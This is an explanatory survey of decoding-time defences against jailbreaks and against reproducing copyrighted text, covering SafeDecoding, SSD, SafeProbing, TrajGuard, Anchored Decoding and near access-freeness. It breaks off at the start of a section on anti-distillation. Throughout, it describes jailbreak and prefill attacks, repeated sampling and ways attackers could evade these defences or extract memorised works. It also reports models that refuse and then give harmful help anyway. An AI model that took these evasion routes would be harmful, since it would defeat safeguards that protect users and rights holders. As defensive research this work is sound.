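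The table works through one step for a jailbreak prompt, with invented probabilities for five shared candidates.

| First token | Original, p | Expert, p′ | Score, p + 3(p′ − p) | Probability if negative scores become zero | Probability if softmax converts the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Sorry | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| As | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
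| Here | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.04 | −1.48 | 0 | 0.02 |

Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the answer begins with "I" and probably becomes a refusal. If the provider samples instead, it has to convert the scores into probabilities, and the result depends on the method. Setting negative scores to zero rules out "Here" and "Sure". Softmax, an example given by Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, leaves them a combined probability of 12%.

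On a harmless question the two models mostly agree, so the rule changes little. If the original gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "I" 0.08, and the expert gives them 0.75 and 0.12, their scores are 0.65 and 0.20, and "Sure" still scores higher.

### How well SafeDecoding works

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on five open models with about 7 billion parameters each, against six kinds of jailbreak. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for prompts that make a model comply, and PAIR has another language model keep rewriting a request. SAP30 is a semi-automatically generated collection of prompts, while DeepInception and Template use ready-made wording. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded without a defence and with SafeDecoding.

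| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | SAP30 | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100 → 4 | 88 → 0 | 88 → 4 | 100 → 0 | 83 → 9 | 40 → 5 |
| Llama 2 | 32 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 18 → 4 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Guanaco | 98 → 18 | 98 → 10 | 72 → 6 | 100 → 2 | 80 → 16 | 59 → 4 |
| Falcon | 90 → 8 | 82 → 0 | 72 → 12 | 96 → 0 | 88 → 7 | 62 → 8 |
| Dolphin | 96 → 24 | 98 → 40 | 82 → 64 | 100 → 100 | 89 → 65 | 89 → 44 |

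The method did worst on Dolphin, an "uncensored" model. Dolphin refused so rarely that Xu and colleagues had to instruct it to reject requests before they could collect refusals for its expert.

These percentages probably overstate how well SafeDecoding works, because an attack counts as a failure if the answer contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and SafeDecoding makes such phrases more likely. Xu and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. On Vicuna, the two measures agree, and the average harm scores with SafeDecoding were all below 1.5. On Guanaco, DeepInception succeeded only 2% of the time by the phrase count, yet its answers had an average harm score of 2.54. On Dolphin, the harm score for the same attack rose from 3.04 to 3.60 with SafeDecoding. Xu and colleagues also report that 31 of 250 answers, about one in eight, began with a refusal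 and then gave the harmful help anyway, though they call such cases rare.

The rule made ordinary answers slightly worse and slower. On MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Generating each token took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2. Applying the rule only to the opening of an answer helps limit both effects. When Vicuna's expert wrote the whole answer by itself, its MT-Bench score was 3.46, because it refused many harmless requests.

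Later tests of SafeDecoding by other researchers were less favourable. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran seven jailbreak methods against two newer models and judged the answers with a safety classifier. SafeDecoding raised the share of attacks that got safe answers from 31% to 33% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 12% to 19% on Mistral 7B. Newer attacks don't fully explain the difference from the earlier results, because AutoDAN, which SafeDecoding had stopped completely on Vicuna, still succeeded on 81% of the requests to Qwen2.5. Stricter judging may also have contributed, since a classifier can mark an answer as harmful even when it starts with an apology.

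### Answers that begin with the attacker's words

A rule for the first two tokens depends on the model choosing how the answer starts, but with prefill the user writes the start. Wang and colleagues inserted the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Safety training often affects mainly the opening of an answer, so a model tends to carry on once the opening appears to agree to help. SafeDecoding's expert model has the same weakness because it was trained only on refusals that start at the first word.

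Their alternative, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), can intervene throughout the answer. It builds on speculative sampling, a standard way to speed up a large model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to go back to refusing even after an answer has started harmfully. This model both drafts the tokens and serves as the safety expert.

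SSD measures the share of drafted tokens that pass the check in each short run of tokens. The two models mostly agree on mathematics questions but agree much less on harmful requests with a prefilled opening, especially early in the answer. While agreement is high, SSD chooses among tokens that both models rank highly and gives the small model little weight (α = 0.3 for Llama 2). If this shared list lacks the large model's most probable tokens, SSD uses the large model's list instead. When agreement drops, SSD accepts candidates from either model's list and raises α to 0.8.

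Accepting words from either list matters because the large model may rank a word that leads to a refusal too low for it to appear on both. Suppose that partway through a harmful answer the large model gives "However" a probability of 0.001 and the small model gives it 0.70. The score for "However" is 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.699, or 0.56. A word that continues the harmful answer, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, scores 0.22, so the answer turns towards a refusal.

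The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with a 20-token prefill.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34 | 35 | 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32 | 31 | 5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 69 | 69 | 10 |

SafeDecoding made practically no difference. On Llama 2 7B, SSD did nearly as well as fine-tuning the model to recover from harmful openings, and on Vicuna it did better. It also reduced the time per token by 8% to 29%. However, guidance from a small model can make a larger one worse at difficult tasks. With SSD, Llama 2 13B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. On Vicuna, SSD was also slightly worse than SafeDecoding against other kinds of jailbreak, possibly because TinyLlama's conversational style is so different from Vicuna's.

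A provider can remove the prefill option, as Anthropic has done, but an answer can still start harmlessly and become dangerous later. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal states of models as they answered jailbreak prompts. Vicuna's states moved towards those typical of harmful requests almost at once, but Llama 2's took more than 37 tokens to do so. A rule that stops after two tokens would miss that change.

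### Scoring the answer as it grows

*Immune* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) guides decoding with a reward model trained to score how safe a text is. Unlike a fixed list of refusal words, a reward model can be used to assess whether the middle of an answer is dangerous. Immune is designed for models that read images as well as text, since a harmful request can be hidden in a picture. At each step, the method compares a handful of likely tokens and favours those that lead to safer text. This is a tilt with the reward in place of the penalty and the sign reversed.

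Immune reduced the success rate of text-based jailbreaks on the image-reading model LLaVA-1.6 by 57.82%. Across several models, the average attack success rate fell from 53% to 12%, while scores on a general test of image understanding hardly changed. The extra scoring raised LLaVA-1.6's average response time from 3.5 to 4.9 seconds. The tests used fixed collections of attacks, so they don't show how well Immune would work against someone trying to mislead its reward model.

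A picture can make a harmlessly worded request dangerous. For example, "How do I run faster?" is worrying if the picture shows someone beside a cliff rather than in a park. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-VL 7B responded correctly to 94% of safe chat cases of this kind but only 7% of unsafe ones. Replacing the pictures with blank images barely changed the scores, which suggests that the model was responding to the text alone.

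SafeCoDe computes the logits twice, once with the original picture and once with a blurred, noisy copy, and subtracts a multiple of the second set from the first. This favours tokens that depend on what the picture shows. The subtraction alone raised accuracy on unsafe chat cases only to 10%, so SafeCoDe also uses another model to classify the question as safe or unsafe in the pictured setting. For roughly the first five tokens, it raises the logits of refusal words if the question is classified as unsafe and lowers them if it is classified as safe. The full method gave the best balance between missed dangers and needless refusals on all four models tested. However, the classifying model is a new target for attackers. If they can get it to classify a harmful question as safe, SafeCoDe makes a refusal less likely than it would have been with no defence.

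### Stopping the answer partway through

Some recent methods use the model's probabilities during decoding to decide when to stop. Zhao and colleagues noticed that jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a warning that the content is illegal. Their method, SafeProbing, tests for this at about 20% of decoding steps, chosen at random. It appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the unfinished answer and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If the probability is high enough, SafeProbing stops decoding and gives the user a fixed refusal.

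Decoding stops when the average loss per token of "illegal and unethical" falls below a threshold of 2. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so this threshold corresponds to a geometric mean probability of e⁻², or about 0.14, per token. To better separate harmful answers from harmless ones, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model on a small set of labelled answers. The copy checks the answers while the original model still generates them, so their quality hardly changes.

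With SafeProbing, Qwen2.5 answered 95% of the jailbreak attacks safely and Mistral 98%, compared with 33% and 19% with SafeDecoding. In a standard test of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions, Qwen2.5 wrongly refused 18 and Mistral 11. The timing of the check mattered more than the fine-tuning. On three of the attacks, Qwen2.5 averaged 93% safe answers with the fine-tuned copy and 90% without it. When the check ran only once, at the end of the answer, the model resisted 29% of attacks by AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer version of AutoDAN. Checking 5% of the steps along the way raised that to 93%. The signal the check detects is strongest right after the harmful passage and fades as the text continues.

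TrajGuard monitors the model's hidden states instead of its probabilities. It compares the states in eight layers with those that typical harmless and harmful instructions produce, and averages the resulting risk score over recent tokens. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, decoding pauses while a language model reads the text so far and either ends the answer or resets the score and lets it continue. Across 12 attacks on open models, TrajGuard stopped 95% of attempts on average. It raised false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of harmless requests and added a delay of 5.2 milliseconds per token. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar probe to models that read images, but uses it to correct the answer step by step towards safety instead of ending it.

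Stopping the answer prevents a problem that SafeDecoding has, where the model refuses and then helps anyway. But if the service shows the answer word by word, the user has already seen everything before the stop. A provider can avoid this by holding back a stretch of text until it passes the checks, though this makes the reply appear more slowly.

### Asking again

Most of these tests draw one answer for each prompt, but an attacker can ask as often as the provider allows and needs only one useful answer. If each answer has an independent 0.5% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is about 63% after 200 attempts (1 − 0.995^200) and over 99% after 1,000.

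A better defence slows this attack but doesn't make it impossible. Reducing the chance of a harmful answer per sample from 0.5% to 0.05% lowers the attacker's chance of getting one in 200 samples to about 10%, but 2,000 samples bring it back to 63%. In general, after a tenfold reduction, an attacker needs about ten times as many samples. That may still deter many people, and a provider can notice an account that sends the same dangerous request thousands of times. Setting the probability of every harmful answer to zero would stop the attack completely, but no one can list all the wordings a harmful answer might take.

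The chance of getting a toxic text depends heavily on the number of samples. In the DetoxiGen results, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 11.5%. If all prompts are equally risky, that is about 0.5% per text, and the same model would produce at least one toxic text in 200 about 62% of the time.

Published attack success rates, by contrast, usually can't go into this calculation. SSD's rate of about 6% on Llama 2 7B came from greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time. About 19 of 330 requests produced a harmful answer, and an attacker would gain nothing by repeating the other 311 unchanged. Under random sampling, some of those 311 might occasionally produce a harmful answer, but a test with one answer per request can't show how many. Xu and colleagues saw signs of this with SafeDecoding. When they replaced greedy decoding with random sampling, attacks succeeded more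 often as they let the model choose from more tokens, because the harmful openings SafeDecoding had suppressed could come up again.

### Safety under different decoding settings

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more thorough check called a jailbreak oracle. Given a model, a prompt and a decoding setting, it must determine whether any harmful answer has a probability above a chosen threshold. Trying every answer is impossible, because with ten choices at each step, a reply of only 20 tokens has 10²⁰ versions.

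The BOA program first samples ten ordinary answers from the target model. If none is harmful, it searches through possible answers token by token, while a language model scores unfinished answers for how promising they look. BOA tries likely and unlikely options equally often in the first 20 tokens, because the target model would usually refuse there. After that, it follows the target model's probabilities to keep the text coherent. The search is limited to ten minutes per prompt.

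Long answers always have tiny probabilities, so BOA sets its threshold relative to a typical answer of the same length. By default, a harmful answer counts if it is at least one ten-thousandth as likely as the typical one. Lin and colleagues compare this to something that happens once in 10,000 attempts. The comparison is loose because a typical answer's exact wording may itself be rare, but there may also be many harmful wordings, whose probabilities add up.

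On 128 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording, BOA found a harmful answer to 95% with Vicuna, 34% with Gemma 3 4B, 24% with Llama 3.1 8B and 7% with Llama 2 7B. With the same amount of computation, simple repeated sampling from Llama 3.1 8B found harmful answers to only 12%. BOA's 24% for that model is a lower bound, because it ran out of time on 70% of the requests. It ruled out a sufficiently likely harmful answer for only the remaining 6% or so.

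BOA found harmful answers for 24% of the requests with Llama 3.1's default decoding setting, and for more than 90% with top-k sampling. The default is top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If "I" has a probability of 0.95 as the start of a refusal, top-p removes every other opening. Top-k sampling with k = 5 keeps four alternatives however unlikely they are, and one of them may lead to a harmful answer. For 30 of the 128 requests, the default setting seemed safe but every other setting that Lin and colleagues tried was unsafe.

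One suspected cause is that safety training is overfitted to the default settings. Whatever the cause, a provider that lets users change these settings has to test every combination it offers, and a developer that publishes weights can't control which settings people use. Testing only with greedy decoding can also miss many harmful answers. Prompts from the automated attack TAP succeeded 13% of the time on Qwen 3 with greedy decoding, but BOA found harmful answers to 47% of the same prompts.

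Safety training can remain effective under such changes. Lin and colleagues also tested a model that had gone through latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely even when developers disturb its internal states. BOA found no harmful answers under the default setting and found them for only 2% of requests with top-k. This training appears to make harmful continuations unlikely at many points in the answer, whereas SafeDecoding changes probabilities only at the start.

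### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how SafeDecoding works might design prompts that make the model open with an apology and then give a harmful answer anyway, which already happens by accident. Xu and colleagues expected attackers to adapt, and suggested choosing α and the number of altered tokens at random for each answer, which would make a carefully tuned prompt less reliable. But an attacker who can retry will eventually get weak settings, so the provider has to choose a range in which even the weakest settings are good enough.

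SafeProbing has a comparable weakness, because it always tests the same phrase. Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of phrase matters a great deal. Under one attack, the average loss on Qwen2.5 was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" but 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". SafeProbing stops an answer only when the loss is below a threshold, and 4.39 is far above it. An attacker could look for harmful answers that the phrase doesn't naturally follow, and a provider could respond by testing several phrases.

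Attackers can also bypass the decoding defence. Anyone who can fine-tune a model, whether with a copy of the weights or through the provider's service, may be able to train away its refusals. Providers should therefore repeat their safety tests after every round of customer fine-tuning. A user who can force the output into a fixed format may effectively block the words that would begin a refusal. Providers that offer this feature should allow a refusal in every format and check the content of the finished answer.

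## Can a model be guaranteed not to reproduce protected text?

A provider can guarantee that its model never writes any sequence of words on a list. It can also guarantee that the model's answers stay within a set distance of what a model that never saw the protected work would write. Neither guarantee rules out copying. The model can still write near-copies of the listed sequences, and if the distance is measured as an average, it can still copy a good deal of text exactly.

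### Blocking exact sequences

The simplest control is a mask that depends on the last few tokens. MemFree, which Ippolito and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a list of every run of n consecutive tokens in the protected text. Before each step, it compares the last n − 1 tokens of the answer with the list and masks any next token that would complete a listed run. The list can cover an entire training set if the provider stores it in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that tests whether an item is in a set and occasionally reports a match for an item that isn't. With n = 10, no answer can share ten consecutive tokens with the listed text.

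Near-copies pass because the count restarts after every difference. When the mask blocks the tenth token, the model produces a different one, perhaps a synonym or a comma, and may then return to the memorised text for another nine tokens. An answer could match the original in 90% of its tokens this way. A user can also ask for the text in capital letters, which produces different tokens throughout. Ippolito and colleagues warned in the title of their paper that preventing verbatim output gives "a false sense of privacy". In *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) point out that such filters catch only consecutive verbatim matches and that the forced changes can introduce false statements.

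Blocking shorter runs of tokens catches more near-copies but also blocks ordinary phrases. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) tested MemFree on Llama 3.1 70B by having the model continue passages from well-known novels. Blocking runs of only three tokens reduced the share of continuations whose vocabulary overlapped heavily with the original text from 27% to 3%. Fluency, rated from 1 to 5 by another language model, fell from 4.04 to 3.18.

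### Comparing with a model that never saw the work

Under US copyright law, a work can infringe without matching the original exactly. Someone who sues for infringement has to show that the defendant had access to the original and produced something substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem therefore don't infringe each other's copyright.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this idea into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness. For each protected work C, it uses a safe model, S_C, trained without access to C. The released model Q satisfies the condition with budget K if, for every prompt x and every work C,

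D(Q(·|x) ‖ S_C(·|x)) ≤ K

The distributions here cover whole answers. D can be the KL divergence or the maximum divergence, which is the largest value of ln(Q(y)/S_C(y)) over all answers y. Vyas and colleagues state their budgets in bits instead of nats.

If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for it to be repeated, the safe model will repeat it, so the condition lets the released model do the same. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor.

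Vyas and colleagues divide the training data into two halves, so that each work appears in only one, and train a model on each half. For any given work, at least one of the models was therefore not trained on it. This avoids training a separate safe model for every protected work, which would be far too expensive. To limit the maximum divergence, the provider gives each answer a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. To limit the KL divergence, it makes the probability proportional to the square root of their product.

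Suppose one model outputs a certain novel half the time, the other outputs a different novel half the time, and both otherwise output the same ordinary text. The smaller of the two probabilities is zero for each novel, so the combined model outputs only ordinary text. Its maximum divergence from either model is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

This works only if the provider can keep each work in one half. Reviews, quotations and pirated copies can put the same paragraph in both halves. The provider also can't compute the combined distribution directly, because there are too many possible answers.

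### Combining two models token by token

CP-Fuse, Abad and colleagues' method, makes the calculation manageable by combining the two models one token at a time. Equal weighting at every step works poorly, because a model that has memorised a passage can assign its next token a high enough probability to outweigh the other model repeatedly. CP-Fuse tracks the probability each model assigns to the answer so far and shifts weight away from the model with the higher probability. If one model has been reproducing memorised text, the other increasingly determines the next token.

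Abad and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to memorise, each with more than 50 passes over 3,000 examples. In the worst 5% of cases, a StarCoder model prompted with its own training tasks reproduced an average of 2,489 consecutive characters of Python code. Combining two such models with equal weights reduced this to 342 characters, and CP-Fuse reduced it to 59.

Near-copies were harder to remove. On a scale where 0 means identical text, CP-Fuse's programs scored 0.23 against the memorised originals, while its answers to new tasks scored 0.52 against their reference solutions. For abstracts of mathematics papers, the two scores were much closer, at 0.62 and 0.68.

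### How Anchored Decoding works

Anchored Decoding pairs a risky model, trained on text that may include protected works, with a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It does not require dividing the training data. The safe model can be much smaller than the risky one. TinyComma, which He and colleagues trained to accompany the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, has 1.8 billion parameters.

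The provider chooses an allowance k per token and a maximum answer length T, which give a total budget of K = kT. At each step, the decoder computes the next-token distributions of the risky and safe models. If the risky distribution's KL divergence from the safe one is within the current allowance, the decoder uses the risky distribution unchanged. Otherwise, it uses the closest distribution to the risky one that the allowance permits. This is a geometric mixture of the two models' distributions, and a short numerical search finds the mixing weight that uses up the allowance exactly.

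Suppose the risky model gives the next word of a memorised sentence a probability of 0.98, the safe model gives it 0.02, and the models agree on the relative odds of all the other words. The KL divergence between them is 3.7 nats. An allowance of 1.5 nats gives the risky model a weight of 0.53 and lowers the memorised word's probability to 0.56. An allowance of 0.5 nats lowers it to 0.27.

A fixed allowance would be wasteful, because the models agree closely on most tokens and need little of it there. The decoder therefore saves what it doesn't use. It also starts with a debt if the prompt looks like memorised text. To calculate the debt, it compares the two models' probabilities for each token of the prompt, takes the five tokens that the risky model favoured most strongly over the safe one, and averages the logarithms of those ratios, counting any negative ones as zero. A debt of 4 nats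 means that the risky model typically gave these tokens about 55 times the probability that the safe model did. The allowance for token number t is

k_t = max(0, tk − spending so far − debt)

The table shows five tokens with k = 1.5 and a debt of 4. In this example, the answer happens to follow the memorised text, and the models nearly agree on the fourth token.

| Token | Allowance, nats | Divergence between models, nats | Spent, nats | Probability of the memorised word |
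|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Same as in the risky model |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 0.85 |

The safe model alone determines the first two words, so the answer will probably diverge from the memorised text before the allowance becomes large. If it doesn't, the unused allowance that has built up can permit copying, as happens at the fifth token.

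The allowances for each token together keep the KL divergence for the whole answer to at most K. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers equals the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over answers drawn from the released model. The allowance for token t is whatever remains of tk after subtracting the debt and the divergence already used. After t tokens, the decoder has therefore used at most tk minus the debt, or nothing if the debt is larger. This limit holds for every possible answer, so it also holds on average, and the total can't exceed K.

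He and colleagues also give a version that limits the maximum divergence. It caps each token's probability at e^(k_t) times the safe model's probability, then scales up the probabilities of tokens below their caps until the total is one. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms of the ratios to the safe model's probabilities add up, and their sum again stays within K. This version is much stricter for a memorised word: with an allowance of 1.5 nats, the word with a safe probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.09, compared with 0.56 in the KL version.

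### Tests on sixteen novels

He and colleagues tested Anchored Decoding on passages from 16 novels that are under US copyright and that language models have probably memorised, including *The Hunger Games* and *The Goldfinch*. They used six measures of copying, such as the longest run of words shared with the original and the share of answers that overlap heavily with it. For each measure, they calculated how much of the gap between the risky and safe models a method closed, and averaged the six results. A method that copied as little as the safe model would score 100%.

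Anchored Decoding closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one, while keeping fluency and factual accuracy close to the risky model's. The longest run of words shared with the original averaged 10.7 words for Llama 3.1 70B, the risky model, and 1.7 for TinyComma, the safe one. Closing 75% of the gap on this measure would leave an average run of about four words.

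The next table shows the best quality each method reached with this pair while closing at least 75% of the gap. The first two rows show results for each model on its own. Factual accuracy is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words, such as "the" and "because", from the smaller model.

| Method | Factual accuracy | Fluency, 1 to 5 |
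|---|---|---|
| Risky model alone | 0.52 | 4.04 |
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.02 |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

CP-Fuse was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was designed for two equally capable models trained on separate data, and here one was a small model that had little factual knowledge.

With the other five pairs of models, Anchored Decoding also scored best among the methods that closed 75% of the gap. In most of these pairs, the two models divide text into tokens differently, so He and colleagues ran the method on bytes, the units in which computers store characters. They also tried a milder test of near-copying. Models wrote stories from a one-sentence plot summary, and the researchers counted how many of the original characters' names appeared. Anchored Decoding again gave the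 best balance between fluency and avoiding copying, though they turned the debt off because it hurt fluency in this test. They did not test translations of protected text.

Saving unspent allowance gave better results than giving each token a fixed allowance or letting the risky model write freely until the budget ran out. Removing the debt made the balance slightly worse. Copied passages tended to start near the beginning of an answer, where the debt has its effect.

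When the two models shared a set of tokens, generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the risky model alone. The slowdown was small because the second model is only a fortieth of the risky model's size. The byte version took 1.5 times as long and needed 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte, compared with 0.14 seconds for the risky model. Most of that wait came from calculating the debt.

### What a budget of 20 nats permits

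If the safe model would write a protected text with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ and the provider sets K at 20 nats, how often may the released model write it?

Under the maximum-divergence version, no answer's probability may exceed e^K times its probability under the safe model. With K = 20 and a safe-model probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is e²⁰ × e⁻¹⁰⁰ = e⁻⁸⁰, or about 2 in 10³⁵. The same factor limits the total probability of any group of answers, since the inequality holds for each one. So if the safe model would write something substantially similar to the text with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, the released model will do so with probability at most e⁻⁸⁰.

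The KL version permits far more. Let s be the text's probability under the safe model and q its probability under the released model. Sorting all answers into two groups, the text and everything else, can't increase the KL divergence, so

q ln(q/s) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − s)) ≤ K

Since s is e⁻¹⁰⁰, ln(1/s) is 100 and ln(1 − s) is practically zero. The inequality becomes

100q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) ≤ 20

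The last two terms on the left sum to at least −ln 2, or about −0.69, so 100q can't exceed about 20.69 and q can't exceed 0.207. Solving the inequality exactly gives a maximum of 0.205. A model uses the whole budget if it recites the text in about one answer out of five and otherwise writes what the safe model would.

The two versions differ so much because KL divergence averages the log ratio over all answers. The recited answers have a log ratio of about 98 nats, but they make up only a fifth of all answers, and the others have a log ratio slightly below zero. Vyas and colleagues therefore prove a strong limit for the KL version only by also assuming that the log ratio is nearly the same for almost all answers.

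| Budget K, nats | Highest probability, KL version | Highest probability, maximum-divergence version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | e⁻⁹⁹ |
| 20 | 0.205 | e⁻⁸⁰ |
| 50 | 0.507 | e⁻⁵⁰ |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

Anchored Decoding is usually safer than its KL guarantee implies, because it limits the KL budget available at each step of every answer. The limit of 0.205 applies if the safe model assigns high probability to every token in the text except one extremely unlikely one, and the whole budget is still unused when the decoder reaches that token. Suppose instead that the text has 100 tokens, each with a safe probability of e⁻¹, and the decoder can use 0.2 nats on each. Each token's probability can then rise to at most 0.68, so the probability of the whole text is at most about e⁻³⁹. Real prose mixes likely and unlikely tokens, so the limit for a real passage lies between these extremes.

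The budgets in the tests were much larger than 20 nats. He and colleagues use k = 1.5 as a representative setting, with answers of up to 200 tokens, which makes K equal to 300 nats. This budget gives no guarantee for any text that the safe model would write with a probability above e⁻³⁰⁰. If the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of e⁻³, or about 0.05, the KL guarantee allows the released model to reproduce the passage half the time. The evidence that copying falls at this setting therefore comes almost entirely from the experiments and the step-by-step limits, rather than from the guarantee for the whole answer.

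### Copying that stays within the budget

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) argues that near access-freeness is the wrong definition, because a model can satisfy it and still let users copy protected works word for word.

One reason is that the budget applies to each answer separately. If a user asks for the text above in ten pieces, giving the model the earlier pieces each time, the safe model might write each new piece with probability e⁻¹⁰. A budget of 20 nats is more than enough to let a model write each piece with certainty, so ten permitted answers can contain the entire text, even under the maximum-divergence version.

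Cohen proves that a smaller budget doesn't solve the problem in general. In the proof, the safe model only tosses fair coins, and the released model encodes the training data in slightly biased ones. With a budget of 0.1 bits, a coin can show the correct bit about 53.6% of the time. A user can then determine that bit with more than 99.9% confidence from about 2,000 requests, and recover the whole dataset by repeating this for every bit. The definition therefore doesn't exclude such a model, though no ordinary model would behave like this.

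The other objection concerns a single request and applies to the combination of two models that were each trained on half the data. Copyright protects a work's wording but not its ideas. Cohen imagines models that store each training text under a description of its ideas and return the text when a prompt matches the description. Only one of the two models has stored a given book. When a prompt matches the book's description, that model returns the book with certainty and gives every other answer a probability of zero. The other model generates ordinary text and gives the book a tiny but nonzero probability. The combination takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each answer, which is zero for everything except the book, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one makes the book certain.

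The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds in this case, because the budget it guarantees depends on the prompt and becomes enormous when the two models disagree completely. Anchored Decoding avoids this failure by using the same K for every prompt. The construction also needs probabilities of exactly zero, which softmax never produces. If the model with the book gave other answers a total probability of even one in a million, those answers would usually outweigh a book to which the other model assigns almost no probability.

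Cohen also discusses experiments in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked image generators with this kind of protection. They got an infringing image in 0.4% of single attempts when they used an image's original caption as the prompt. Asking repeatedly raised their success rate to 13.6%, and specially optimised prompts raised it to 77%. Cohen considers this good evidence of a weakness but notes that the protection they tested differed from the published algorithm.

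A defender of near access-freeness can reply that these proofs use models built to leak. Cohen concedes that the condition "may still provide useful protection in many natural settings". The debt in Anchored Decoding also makes it harder to copy a text in pieces, because a prompt that contains the previous piece looks memorised and reduces the allowance for the next one. But the decoder doesn't record how much of the allowance earlier answers used. A provider could keep a running total for each account, though an attacker could open more accounts.

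Cohen's alternative protects users who wouldn't have copied anyway. It considers how likely a person would be to copy a work when using a model trained without it, and requires the risk with the real model to stay small whenever that probability is small enough. It covers any number of requests. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single training item has much influence on the model, can meet this requirement if no protected work's wording appears in more than one item. In its basic form, the risk of copying is at most about

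e^ε × N × β

where β is the person's probability of copying without access, N is the number of protected works behind the training data, and ε measures how much influence a single item can have. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the first two factors multiply to about 30 million. Keeping the risk below 10% then requires a β of about three in a billion. Cohen guesses that a careful person could achieve something between one in a million and one in a billion. Cohen also considers it hopeless to build a clean enough dataset for training a large model from scratch, but thinks it possible for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items.

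The lawyers Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann raise a separate objection. They argue that a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that the same text could have come from elsewhere. Cohen agrees, because a model trained on a book has had access to it, whatever a safe model might have written, so the condition helps a provider only by making similar output unlikely. He and colleagues also say that their guarantee does not certify that an answer is lawful. They add that it depends on the safe model being free of protected text, but openly licensed blogs can contain famous passages from novels.

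### Where the guarantee stops applying

The guarantee covers text drawn at random from the released distribution. If a service mixes the models and then applies greedy decoding, a memorised word with a released probability of 0.56 becomes certain, which uses 3.9 nats when the allowance was 1.5. To avoid this, He and colleagues apply temperature and similar settings to both models before mixing them. A provider that lets users adjust logits has to apply those adjustments to both models before mixing too.

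Returning probabilities along with the text also weakens the protection. An attacker who has a copy of the safe model can divide each released probability by the safe model's probability for the same token. Whatever the mixing weight, these ratios rank the tokens by how strongly the risky model favours them over the safe model, and a memorised word will often come first. The attacker can then add that word to the prompt and ask again. This attack doesn't work while the allowance is zero and the safe model alone chooses the tokens.

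Anyone who has the risky model's weights can run it without Anchored Decoding, as with any decoding rule. Vyas and colleagues note that their condition covers only a model's outputs, so a model could satisfy it even if its weights contained the entire training set. Anyone can download the weights of all three risky models in the Anchored Decoding tests, so a company that hosts them can use the method to protect its own output but can't stop someone else from extracting the novels. Differentially private training would still protect the works after the weights were published, because its guarantee covers the weights.

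## How can a model's answers be made hard to learn from?

A provider can favour tokens that keep an answer correct but make a student model worse when it trains on that answer. The provider doesn't know which student an attacker will train, so it estimates the harm on a proxy student, usually a smaller model run alongside its own. In several of the first tests, students lost more than ten points of accuracy while the provider's model lost fewer than five. Those students were all passive, meaning they trained on the answers unchanged.

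### What one training step does to a student

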